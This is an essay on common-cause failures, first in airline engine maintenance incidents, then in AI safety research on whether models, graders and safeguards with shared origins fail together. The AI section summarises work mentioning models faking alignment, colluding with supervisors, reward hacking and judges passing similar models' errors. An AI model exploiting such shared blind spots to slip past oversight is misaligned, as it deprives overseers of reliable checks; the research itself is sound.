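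The rule requires some of what the two men in Miami had in common. Everyone who does ETOPS-specific work must complete the airline's own ETOPS training, and the airline has one maintenance document and one parts programme. An airline has good reason to want its mechanics to follow the same method, but a mistake in the training, the document or the parts programme affects all of them.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the sizes. Take Eastern's own estimate of its error rate, 40 bare detectors per million changes. Assume that one error in ten has a cause that any technician would share, such as a bad batch on the shelf. Assume also that a technician working alone repeats half of his other errors on the second engine, that a supervisor stops four in five of those repeats, and that a leak test catches the fault 95% of the time. For a twin, the chance that both engines leave the hangar without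 seals is then:

| Who does the work | Per million visits, no leak test | Per million visits, with the test |
|---|---|---|
| One technician alone | 22 | 1.1 |
| One technician, supervised | 7.6 | 0.4 |
| A different technician for each engine | 4 | 0.2 |

Two fully independent technicians would both make the error about once in 600 million visits. With shared causes included, the rate is four in a million, more than 2,000 times higher. Using a second technician is still worthwhile because it cuts the risk about fivefold. But if half the errors had a shared cause, a second technician would cut the risk only from 30 to 20 per million, while the test would still remove 95% of the risk.

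The assumption about the test is the most generous in the table. A test doesn't protect against a shared error if it is wrong in the same way on each engine, as Eastern's was, and a reliable test may be hard to find for other jobs. The SE 170 Task Force, which studied maintenance tasks that are difficult to do or verify, discusses an accident in which a jackscrew failed for lack of grease. There was some sign that a mechanic had tried to lubricate it, but a plug of dried grease had blocked the channel. The NTSB also doubted the reliability of the check that measured wear on the part. A second mechanic could have pumped grease at the same blocked fitting, and the wear check might not have shown that anything was wrong.

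An airline can find out in advance whether its test will reveal a leaking seal by motoring an engine whose detector has no seals and timing how long the oil takes to appear. Eastern ran such a test only after the accident.

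## Identical servicing errors on later aircraft, 1995 to 2026

British Midland flew no ETOPS routes, so the American limit would not have stopped it from doing the same job on both engines of an aircraft in one night. On the night of 22 February 1995, its staff at East Midlands Airport inspected both engines of a Boeing 737-400, G-OBMM. The aircraft took off for Lanzarote at 11:57 the next morning, and about eight minutes later both engines had almost no oil.

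### Two covers left off a Boeing 737

The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the incident to a Boeing 737-400, G-OBMM near Daventry* (1996) gives the inspection interval as 750 flight-hours. An engineer looks at the turbine blades through a borescope, an optical probe that fits through a small port, while an assistant turns the engine's core so that every blade passes the port. To turn the core, someone first has to unbolt a gearbox cover that has two O-rings and keeps the oil in. The manual told mechanics to fit new O-rings, put the cover back and then run the engine at idle to check for leaks.

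A line engineer, whose normal work was servicing aircraft between flights, prepared engine 1 for a borescope inspection and went to another hangar to borrow the borescope. The night controller of the heavy-maintenance base offered to take over the job. He had to do two borescope inspections a year to keep his authorisation and was in danger of losing it. He brought an unlicensed fitter, who prepared engine 2. Different people had removed the covers from the two engines, but the same fitter reassembled both engines and the same controller inspected them. Neither noticed that the covers were still off. Each grey cover hung from its engine on a wire lanyard, against a grey gearbox, and the men worked by torchlight because their lamps did not fit the hangar's sockets.

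Both men worked largely from memory. The controller had some old training notes, which mentioned the covers and the engine run, but he used them mainly to judge the size of any damage. The job card did not require a signature for putting the engines back to normal. The controller was still in charge of the base, and he kept leaving the aircraft to deal with a propeller and other problems.

Nobody ran the engines. The engine manufacturer later found that, with the cover off, turning the engine on its starter (motoring) produced only a very fine oil mist, but running it at idle produced a significant outflow. The motoring check that Eastern relied on after Flight 855 might therefore have missed this fault, even if it lasted 30 seconds.

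During the night the line engineer had pulled the circuit breakers for the hydraulics and the ignition. On the morning of the flight the first officer found the hydraulic breakers open, and an engineer told him it was probably an oversight. The ignition breakers were open too, so anyone who thought about it should have realized that the engines had not run since the inspection. The shift leader wondered how anyone could have done the engine run, but only after the aircraft had left. He and his colleagues were still discussing this when they heard that the aircraft had landed at Luton with no oil pressure.

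The commander noticed both oil gauges at about 15% and falling as the aircraft climbed through 14,000 feet. He trusted the readings, turned back and descended with the engines at idle. The aircraft landed 17 minutes after take-off, and the crew shut down both engines on the runway. Each engine had about 1.4 litres of oil left, out of a maximum of 17. The bearings were in the condition expected at a routine overhaul, so the early decision to turn back probably saved the engines.

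The manager's omissions were common at the airline, so his distraction alone does not explain the incident. When British Midland compared the number of new O-rings drawn from its stores with the number of inspections, it found that engineers routinely reused the old ones. Only about half of its authorised line engineers habitually did the engine run. The quality department had missed both practices because it checked signatures and seldom watched the work, least of all at night. A second engineer could have looked at the second engine afresh, but there was about an even chance he would have skipped the run as well.

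The AAIB asked whether an airline should do this kind of work on every engine in one visit. An idle run would have revealed the missing covers but not necessarily every mistake. The line engineer had loosened a plug on engine 1, and it was still loose at the end of the job. The controller found it only because he happened to meet the line engineer and asked which plugs he had touched. If it had fallen out later, hot gas would have escaped into the space around the engine's core.

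The AAIB recommended that regulators consider advising against work on all engines "at one point in time by the same personnel", where practical. Boeing had already written to airlines in July 1995, suggesting that they use different people for similar systems or do the work on separate visits. British Midland's new rule was stricter for aircraft in service, requiring the aircraft to fly at least once between inspections of its two engines. In heavy maintenance, the rule still allowed both engines to be inspected without a flight in between, with an additional inspection of each.

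### Four engines without seals

On 6 November 1997 the fault from Flight 855 recurred on a British Aerospace 146, a four-engine jet that the Royal Air Force used to carry the royal family and senior politicians. Flight International reported that the aircraft was 15 minutes into a training flight from RAF Northolt when the crew saw all four oil quantity readings fluctuating. They shut down engine 3 at once and diverted to Stansted. They then reduced engines 2 and 4 to idle, shut down engine 2 on the final approach and engine 4 on the runway, and stopped with only engine 1 running.

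All four engines had chip detectors without O-rings. The Ministry of Defence's inquiry, as summarised by the Flight Safety Foundation, found that one person had fitted them all in a single shift. He had no engine training, did not consult the manual and worked unsupervised, and nobody did the required ground checks. As in Miami, the usual source had no replacement detectors, so he got them elsewhere and did not check that they had O-rings.

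A trained mechanic on any one of the engines might have noticed the missing rings, and running the engines on the ground would very likely have shown the leaks. But as on Flight 855, separate mechanics could still have taken detectors without rings from the same source. Changing one engine's detector per visit would have protected the aircraft in either case. Dunsford, a reader of the magazine, suggested this in *Disaster avoided, but could changes in*, and wrote that checking every engine's detectors at the same time was common engineering practice.

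The Flight Safety Foundation also passed on three cases from Boeing, all on four-engine 747s. One approached Rome on two engines because mechanics had fitted two oil filters badly. Another lost two engines during descent because mechanics had installed the oil filter retaining rings incorrectly. The crew of the third abandoned a take-off at San Francisco because the aircraft could not reach take-off power. Someone had left stops on the throttles after a maintenance check.

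### The European rule on identical tasks

The AAIB had made its recommendation to the UK's Civil Aviation Authority and the Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators that shared a code for maintenance companies. The European Union adopted the code in 2003 as Part-145, which applies to companies that maintain airliners, whatever routes the aircraft fly.

The 2003 text dealt with repeated errors directly. It required maintenance companies to have procedures ensuring that, during a single check, no one had to both do and inspect the same dismantling and reassembly on several components of one type fitted to more than one system of the same aircraft. If only one person was available, the work card had to include an extra stage at which that person inspected all the work again. The British Midland incident, in which one fitter and one inspector had restored both engines, is a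 likely origin for this clause, though there were other similar incidents.

Since 2016 the binding text has been more general. A company must have procedures that minimise the risk of someone repeating an error in identical maintenance tasks, and must use a method of catching errors after any critical task. The restriction on one person doing all the work is now in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on how to comply. The guidance also narrows the exception that lets one person do the work and then reinspect it, limiting it to unforeseen circumstances.

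The European rule covers many more flights than the American one but is less strict. An American airline under the ETOPS rule may do the same work on both engines in one visit only if it cannot avoid it. A European company may plan to do so every night as long as it uses different people. Under the European rule, a different person would have had to refit the covers on each of G-OBMM's engines. Eastern, which gave two engines to one man, could have complied by sending a third mechanic.

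### A fault that survived the first flight

In April 2010 mechanics at Exeter removed and refitted the oil coolers on both engines of a Bombardier DHC-8, a twin-engine turboprop, during heavy maintenance. Flight Safety Foundation's *Untiring Efforts* says the aircraft then flew uneventfully to East Midlands Airport to be repainted. On the way back the right engine leaked oil and lost oil pressure, so the crew shut it down. They then noticed that the left engine was also leaking oil and its oil pressure was fluctuating, and they diverted to Bristol and landed safely.

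The AAIB's *Bombardier DHC-8-102, SX-BIO* (2011) describes two O-rings, the smaller one split and the larger one cut, in one groove of the pipe to the left engine's cooler. Mechanics probably damaged the seals on both engines while refitting the coolers.

British Midland's 1995 procedure would have let mechanics work on the second engine after one flight, but the first flight after the faulty work was uneventful. If the aircraft had flown to East Midlands with only one cooler refitted, the engine would have seemed sound, and the company could have made the same mistake on the other. A short ground run might not have shown the leak either. An airline would have needed several flights between the two jobs, or an inspection of the seals before closing the joint. The ETOPS schedule in the earlier example, with about 200 hours between engines, would probably have been enough.

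Some faults of this kind are visible. In 2013 a British Airways Airbus A319 took off from Heathrow after maintenance staff had left the fan cowl doors, the large panels around the engine, unlatched on both engines and nobody had noticed. The Independent's *Failure of 'walk-around inspection' blamed for British Airways' Heathrow emergency landing* reported that one engine caught fire during the half hour or so before the aircraft landed. The AAIB urged ground staff and pilots to check the doors before each flight. The check is the same for both engines, so someone who does not know what an unlatched door looks like, or does not bend down to see the latches, will probably miss both.

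### One fuel treatment for two engines

In all these cases someone had worked on each engine, but on a Jetstar Boeing 787 in 2019 the only relevant work was on the fuel. Airlines use biocides to kill microbes that grow in fuel tanks, because the microbes can corrode the metal or block the fuel supply. On 27 March, Jetstar had the aircraft's three tanks treated at Auckland with a biocide called Kathon FP1.5. Two days later, both engines faltered as the 787 descended towards Kansai airport in Japan with 313 people on board.

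According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2020), the right engine's readings became unstable at 18:53. At 18:57 the left engine fell below idle speed for eight seconds, and about a minute later the right engine did the same for 81 seconds. Both recovered, and the aircraft landed at 19:19.

Kathon contains magnesium salts, which dissolve in any water mixed with the fuel but not in the fuel itself. The salts can settle in the small sliding valves that control how much fuel reaches the engine. On both engines, they had jammed the valve that divides the fuel among the nozzles. It should have moved under half a pound of force, but on the test bench it did not move under 160 pounds. The JTSB thought that the valves moved more freely when fuel pressure was high, as in the cruise, and stuck when it was low. The descent lowered the pressure in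 both engines together, so both malfunctioned within minutes of each other.

The left engine had run for 1,602 hours and the right for 18,556. This difference gave no protection, because the biocide reached both engines on the same day.

The technician may have followed the instructions correctly. The target was 100 parts per million (ppm) across each tank, but the wing tanks already held untreated fuel, so the fuel he added had to be stronger. The manual's formula is

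concentration of added fuel = 100 × (fuel on board + fuel added) ÷ fuel added

The left tank held 6,000 kg and he filled it to 10,000 kg, so the added 4,000 kg needed 250 ppm. The right tank started with 6,500 kg, so the 3,500 kg he added needed about 285 ppm. These doses would give the correct concentration throughout each tank only if the new fuel mixed evenly with the old. The JTSB thought it "somewhat likely" that it had not, and that the engines had received some of the stronger fuel.

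That explanation is uncertain. The airline kept no record of the calculation or the dose, so nobody could check whether the technician had added too much. The treatment cart worked normally when investigators tested it. More than 65 aircraft with the same engine type had received biocide over the previous five years without any reported trouble, which suggests that following the procedure was usually safe. But if the JTSB's explanation is correct, a second technician using the same formula would have added the same excessive dose.

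Engineers also had some difficulty identifying the cause. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Total recall*, the product's data sheet did not mention magnesium, and the connection emerged from an International Air Transport Association fuel manual. Jetstar then stopped using Kathon in its 787s and reviewed its training for unusual maintenance jobs.

The engines' recorders had captured slight oscillations in engine speed, starting with the first flight after the biocide treatment. The oscillations were too small for the pilots to notice and triggered no cockpit message. If someone had looked at the data from that flight and known about the recent treatment, the airline would have had about two days to act.

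### Thirty-eight times the dose

Eleven months later, an Airbus A321 of the British airline Titan Airways received the same treatment overseas, with about 38 times the recommended concentration of Kathon. For the 25 tonnes of fuel in the Jetstar aircraft's centre tank, a 100 ppm dose is about three litres, and a dose 38 times as large would be almost 120 litres. A second person working out the dose independently would very probably have caught the mistake.

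The warning signs were more obvious than on the Jetstar aircraft. *A321, vicinity London Gatwick, UK 2020*, on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, says that the left engine was hard to start for the first and third flights of the day, and that both engines ran abnormally during the third. The AAIB's *Report on the serious incident to Airbus A321-211, G-POWN* (2021) adds that the crew reported signs of a stall in the right engine, meaning a breakdown of the airflow through its compressor. After landing, the line engineer used a troubleshooting procedure from a manual that did not apply to this aircraft, and found no fault.

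The A321 took off from Gatwick at 00:09 on 26 February 2020 without passengers. At about 500 feet the left engine began to surge, and shortly afterwards the crew had indications that the right one had stalled. They found that both engines ran more steadily at low thrust, which was enough to keep the aircraft flying safely, and landed 11 minutes after take-off. Flight Safety Foundation's *Biocide Overdose* reports that the excess Kathon had contaminated the units that regulate each engine's fuel. These engines malfunctioned at high power, whereas the Jetstar engines had failed near idle, so a test at a single power setting could miss one of the faults.

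The line engineer was investigating a stall in the right engine, and looking at that engine alone was a reasonable response to the crew's report. But both engines had problems and the aircraft had just come out of maintenance, which pointed to a shared cause. Investigating only one engine was much less likely to lead anyone to the fuel tanks.

### What the engines had in common

These events differ mainly in how the same fault reached every engine:

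| Event | What the engines shared | When the fault showed | What would probably have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Midland 737, 1995 | One fitter, one inspector, one job card | Minutes after take-off | An idle run |
| RAF BAe 146, 1997 | One untrained person, one source of parts | 15 minutes into the flight | A look for the rings, or a ground run |
| Bombardier DHC-8, 2010 | One refitting job on both coolers | On the second flight | A check of the seals before closing the joints |
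| British Airways A319, 2013 | One maintenance visit that left all the doors unlatched | During the flight | A proper walk-round check |
| Jetstar 787, 2019 | The treated fuel and perhaps the dosing formula | In recorded data on the first flight, to the crew two days later | A look at the engine data after the first flight |
| Titan Airways A321, 2020 | The overdosed fuel | Over several flights in the preceding day | A second calculation of the dose |

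Assigning a different technician to each engine helps most when the mistake comes from one person. The fitter on G-OBMM forgot the covers on both engines, and a colleague working on one of them might well have remembered his. Separate technicians help less when the mistake comes from a document that everyone uses. No job card at British Midland required a signature for the covers, so a second engineer would have had the same gap in his paperwork. They also help less when they collect parts from the same shelf, as Flight 855 showed.

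Using different technicians does not protect against a contaminated fluid. Neither the European rule nor the American limit clearly applies to a biocide treatment, because it is one job on one fuel system rather than the same job done twice. A regulator could count the wing tanks as two separate systems, but if two technicians each treated one tank using the same drum of biocide and the same cart, both engines would still receive the same chemical. Treating the wing tanks on different visits would help more, but it would not remove the risk entirely, because the centre tank normally feeds both engines.

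Assigning two mechanics to a job does not always prevent the same error on both engines. Aerossurance's *The Missing Igniters* describes a night shift on which the engineer in charge removed an igniter from each of an aircraft's two engines so that the engines could be washed. He left the igniters loose in the engine compartments and went to his office, where he assigned two mechanics to do the washing. None of the three signed for the work as they did it. Because one engineer had opened both engines, anything he forgot to tell the mechanics could be forgotten on both.

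### How much servicing adds to the risk

SKYbrary's *Maintenance Error* cites industry studies that attribute as many as 20% of in-flight engine shutdowns to servicing errors. Most of those errors affect only one engine, so the figure doesn't measure how often servicing causes engines to fail together. But servicing errors should account for a much larger share of double failures than of single ones, because ordinary wear rarely stops two engines on the same flight.

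Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 shutdowns come from servicing, and that one servicing error in 20 is also present in the other engine, compared with one in 1,000 of the other causes. Servicing then accounts for 10 double failures and everything else for 0.8, so it causes a fifth of the shutdowns but more than 90% of the double failures. The one in 20 and the one in 1,000 are invented, but together they match the assumption in the ETOPS arithmetic that about 1% of shutdowns have a shared cause.

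Records of two errors give some idea of the real share of omissions with a common cause. Before G-OBMM, other airlines had left off the same cover eight times, three of them after the manufacturer introduced the lanyard. If each of the eight affected a single engine, as the AAIB says the last three did, then mechanics left the cover off ten engines in all, including G-OBMM's two. Only those two omissions had a shared cause, so the common-cause fraction is 0.2. The fraction for Eastern's missing seals was 0.43. Each figure rests on a single event and is probably too high.

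Biocide overdoses are at the other extreme. The JTSB found eight earlier cases, which it thought came from doses of about 1,000 ppm, ten times the correct amount. In six of them neither engine of a twin would start, and in another all four engines of a larger aircraft would not. In the remaining case the crew could not adjust thrust, but it is unclear on how many engines. Even if it was only one, 16 of the 17 affected engines were on aircraft with at least one other affected engine, a common-cause fraction of 0.94. This fraction may also be biased upward, since an airline with trouble in a single engine might never suspect the fuel.

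Because the fraction is so close to 1, an airline can reduce the risk only by making overdoses rarer or finding them before take-off. In seven of the eight earlier cases, the overdose was discovered on the ground because the engines would not start. The Jetstar and Titan engines did start, and both aircraft took off with passengers or crew who had no reason to doubt either engine.

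## Whether AI models with a shared origin make the same errors, 2021 to 2026

Airlines can estimate a common-cause fraction by counting engines that stopped together, even if the cases are few. AI safeguards are too new for such a record, so researchers have either reasoned from how safety techniques work or measured the errors of AI models. Dung and Mai took the first approach, and their example of ten techniques showed how much depends on whether failures coincide. To judge how often failures would coincide, they worked out which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven real techniques.

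Three techniques that developers can easily add to current models came out nearly the same: reinforcement learning from human feedback, its variant in which an AI does the grading, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai judged that five conditions could defeat all three:

- The model's abilities grow so far or so suddenly that its grader can't keep up.
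- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Later training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave in many other areas.
- Judging an answer turns out to be no easier than producing it.
- The model behaves well in training but generalises from it in a dangerous way.

The two techniques that can use an AI supervisor share a further weakness, because the supervisor and the model in training might collude.

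Dung and Mai trace the overlap to the training pipeline. Each technique starts with a pretrained model, adjusts it with similar methods, and relies on a grader who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Two other techniques overlap much less. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and alter the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty. Dung and Mai think only dangerous generalisation would clearly defeat both, so they recommend research on combining the two.

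Dung and Mai call these rough judgements exploratory. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs. Dung and Mai list this technique in their table as not prone to deception or collusion, for example, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

Techniques that share a weakness can still fail separately. Suppose that one case in ten has a condition that makes each of three techniques fail half the time, independently of the others, and that none fails otherwise. Each technique then fails in 5% of cases. If their failures were independent across all cases, all three would fail together in 1 case in 8,000. With the shared weakness, they all fail in 0.1 × 0.5³ of cases, or 1 in 80. That is a hundred times as often, but still only a quarter as often as a single technique fails.

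### Hard cases and shared origins

Nothing in that example requires the three techniques to have a common origin. They fail together because the same cases are hard for all of them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI that writes, protects and tests software, describes a model of this effect that Eckhardt and Lee devised for ordinary programs. Let b(x) be the chance that one system makes a mistake in case x, and t(x) the chance that a second system, checking the first, misses it. Averaged over all cases, the chance that a mistake gets through is

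E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The probability that two systems both fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities plus a covariance, which is positive if the cases that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other. Knight and Leveson found this effect in 27 programs that people had written independently for the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

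Researchers can attribute shared errors to a shared origin only if the errors coincide more often than hard cases alone would cause. Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which a checker misses the first model's own mistakes by the rate at which it misses independently planted ones. A checker that misses 30% of the model's mistakes and 10% of the planted ones has a ratio of 3, whereas independence would give 1.

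Ghanem also lists what two models can share, including pretraining data, starting weights, the training and grading procedure, the software tools around the models, and the written requirement used to check the result. Buying models from two companies removes only some of these, because companies train on overlapping public text. Similarly, the two mechanics in Miami were different people who used the same stock room.

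Two preprints from 2026, which Ghanem summarises, repeated the programming experiment with AI. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus collected 48 programs that coding agents had written for one specification, using 23 models. Failures clustered where the specification was hard or ambiguous, a cause outside the models. Taking a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

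Nogueira and colleagues tested 12 models on 224 problems and found that a vote among five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors were independent. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the wording of the prompts. This suggests that a model's origin matters, but the comparison doesn't show which stage of training is responsible.

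### Hiring algorithms and reward models

Concern about algorithmic monoculture, in which many people rely on one algorithm, came before most of this work. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that firms hiring with the same ranking algorithm can make worse choices as a group, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any one firm's own judgement. Firms that share a ranking share its mistakes, so they lose the chance that one will spot a good candidate whom another has missed. The theory covers firms that use the same finished algorithm, so it doesn't distinguish between the stages of training.

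*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated hiring with 20 language models, 60 CVs and 30 job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none, roughly the share expected with five or six firms ranking independently.

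Some of this overlap is legitimate, since all the firms used the same job description and any competent model should reject some of the same people. Some of it arises because the firms draw their models at random, so 20 firms choosing from 20 models end up with only about 13 different ones.

Work on reward models came closer to isolating the effect of a single stage of training. A reward model scores answers during training in place of a human grader, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Averaging the scores of several reward models should help if they make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) compared groups of reward models that were pretrained separately, from different random starting points, with groups that came from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random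 choices made during fine-tuning.

Groups of reward models did better than a single reward model, whether their members were pretrained separately or only fine-tuned separately, and the separately pretrained groups generalised better. But reward hacking persisted even with separate pretraining, because all the models in a group sometimes gave high scores to the same bad answers. Changing the random seed doesn't change the data, so these shared errors probably came from the pretraining text or from the human preferences that every reward model had learned.

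### Wrong answers in common

Kim and colleagues also measured errors directly, using results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. They then used a regression to estimate how much each shared feature added to this agreement.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
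|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, if models chose at random | 13% | 33% |
| Same wrong answer, measured average | 42% | 60% |
| Added if both come from one company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if both have one architecture | 7.6 points | Not available |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

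Company and architecture account for less than half of the excess agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models of average accuracy would choose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time if they had different companies and architectures, and about 54% of the time if they shared both. On the HELM leaderboard, accuracy made much more difference than the company did.

The random baseline is too low because it assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting. Suppose that on a four-option question one wrong option draws 60% of the wrong answers and the other two draw 20% each. Two unrelated models would then give the same answer on 44% of the questions they both got wrong, not 33%. For that figure to reach 60%, one wrong option would have to draw about three-quarters of the wrong answers. Tempting options could therefore explain a good part of the overlap. The additional overlap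 between models that share a company or architecture is better evidence of origin, because it comes from comparing pairs on the same questions.

Even those points don't show which stage of development causes the shared errors. Models from one company may have the same pretraining data, starting weights, fine-tuning methods and graders all at once, and models with the same architecture often descend from the same released model.

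Public information about the origins of models is not always a good guide to which ones will make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. The figure was 97% for two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other. A common starting model would be the simplest explanation for the Google and Writer pair, though nobody has confirmed it. A customer using one to check the other would think they came from separate suppliers.

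Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that removes the agreement to be expected from accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly and their answers are independent, both will be right on 49% of questions and they will pick the same wrong option on 3% (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3), so they will agree on 52% by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, their similarity is the agreement above chance (0.18) divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance (0.48), or about 0.38. Independent models score 0. The full version of the measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

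Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band, leaving out pairs from the same developer. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models (those fine-tuned to follow requests), which suggests that this tuning contributes to it. Using a different architecture didn't seem to reduce the similarity much. They describe this part of their analysis as preliminary.

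Overlapping pretraining data is another plausible reason why good models from rival companies make similar errors, but neither study varied the data to test this. Both studies used models available by early 2025 and relied mainly on multiple-choice questions. Models that make the same mistakes in chemistry might not miss the same dangerous requests.

### When one model grades another

Shared errors do the most harm when one model checks the other's work. A judge without an answer key relies on its own knowledge, so if it would have made the same mistake, it marks the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves in this way, especially models from the same company or family. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge rejects correct answers that it believes are false.

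Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the written answers of 39 models. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. This put the two models in the wrong order, because Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlation between score and similarity still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. A judge of a different brand is therefore not necessarily independent of the model it scores.

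The same group also tested what happens when a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The strong models began with an average accuracy of 75.1% and gained 7.4 points by training on the weak models' labels, which were only 4.1 points more accurate than the strong models had been at the start. The gain was larger when the two models had made different mistakes beforehand, and this relationship was weaker but still present after allowing for the gap in accuracy between them.

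Both results indicate that the grading stage is one of the stages that matter. They are correlations, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody has a good way to make one model less similar to another without also making it worse.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Experiments on finished models can't easily separate the stages that those models share. Researchers can do this if they make both models themselves, as in the work on subliminal learning that Cloud and colleagues began in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic design:

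1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining numbers.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

In many of these tests, the student named the teacher's animal far more often than before, although its training data mentioned no animals. Cloud and colleagues found this effect only when the teacher and student shared a starting model.

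A simplified version of their theoretical argument shows why the start could matter. Suppose the teacher's weights are the starting weights plus a small change δ, which carries the preference. To a first approximation, its outputs on any input differ from the original model's by Jδ, where J is a matrix that converts changes in weights into changes in outputs. A student with the same starting weights has the same J. When it trains to match the teacher's outputs, its weights move in the direction JᵀJδ. The overlap between that movement and δ is

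δᵀ(JᵀJδ) = |Jδ|²

which is never negative. The student's weights therefore move towards the teacher's, or at worst sideways, even if the only inputs are numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In one test, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The share was 12.9% when they removed the standard opening instructions that the student had seen in training, and about 10% when they used a much larger add-on. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and they saw no effect in Llama 3.1.

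Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the effect when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. They also varied what the teacher and student had in common, and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table gives their results for number sequences. Its last column covers only the runs in which the student beat every control.

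| What teacher and student shared | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same finished pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial random weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the pretraining data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

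Every row is well above chance, so transfer does not strictly require a shared start. This contradicts *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that teacher and student must begin with the same weights to develop matching internal structures. But transfer was far stronger between copies of one pretrained model than in any other case. In a second model family, OLMo, the median gain was 9.6 points for copies of one model and between 2.1 and 3.4 for the rest. Sharing a pretraining corpus increased transfer slightly more in OLMo than sharing initial weights did. For data made of numbers, the starting model matters most, and the pretraining data adds a little.

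The result changed with a second method, in which the teacher acted more like a grader. The student wrote ordinary text, the teacher supplied its own probabilities for each next word, and the student was trained to match them. Copies of the same model had no consistent advantage, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Much of it seems to have passed directly through the probabilities that the teacher gave to animal names. When the researchers removed those names from the calculation in a related test, transfer dropped sharply, and almost none remained between two Pythia models of different sizes. Using different starting models offers little protection if one model grades another this closely.

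It is also unclear whether the student model acquires the teacher's preference for an animal or only the concept of that animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the experiments can't distinguish the two because the teacher usually loves the animal. A preference for wolves also differs from a blind spot in a safeguard. Still, a developer might well train a classifier on text from the model it will guard, with both built from the same starting model. These experiments give some reason to think the classifier could pick up a flaw that nobody would find by reading the training data.

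### Seven safeguards around one model

Safeguards have had less study. Goel and colleagues note that some researchers proposed unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to training the model to refuse, but later work found that unlearning functioned much like refusal training.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around one model, Vicuna-7B. Two were probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, one at a middle layer and one at an early layer. Another was a guard model, a separate network that screens requests and answers. They tested each safeguard separately on the same 100 harmful requests, repeated every test three times, and recorded which requests produced a harmful answer.

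Some requests get a harmful answer nearly every time and others hardly ever do, so the researchers measured a baseline. They ran the same test several times on the model with no safeguard and compared which requests got a harmful answer in each run. The average correlation between any two runs was 0.620. There was no safeguard to fail, so this agreement must come from the model, the requests and the testing method. Two safeguards must therefore show a correlation above 0.620 before anyone can say that their designs make them fail together.

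The two probes, which read the same network, had the highest correlation of all 21 pairs, at 0.646, only slightly above the baseline of 0.620. Two safeguards that each fail on one request in ten would both fail on 1 request in 100 if they were independent, 6.6 in 100 at the baseline correlation, and 6.8 in 100 at 0.646. The difference is also well within the noise, since the three estimates of the baseline ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. Only five pairs were above the baseline. Once Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for how readily the unprotected model gave a harmful answer to each request, 71% of the association among the safeguards other than the guard model disappeared.

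This is the best evidence so far against the idea that safeguards on one network must share extra blind spots, but it is weaker than it looks because neither probe blocked a single request on Vicuna in these tests. Their lists of failures were in effect two more runs of the unprotected model, so a correlation close to the baseline was almost inevitable. We therefore can't tell from this result whether detectors that work would fail together.

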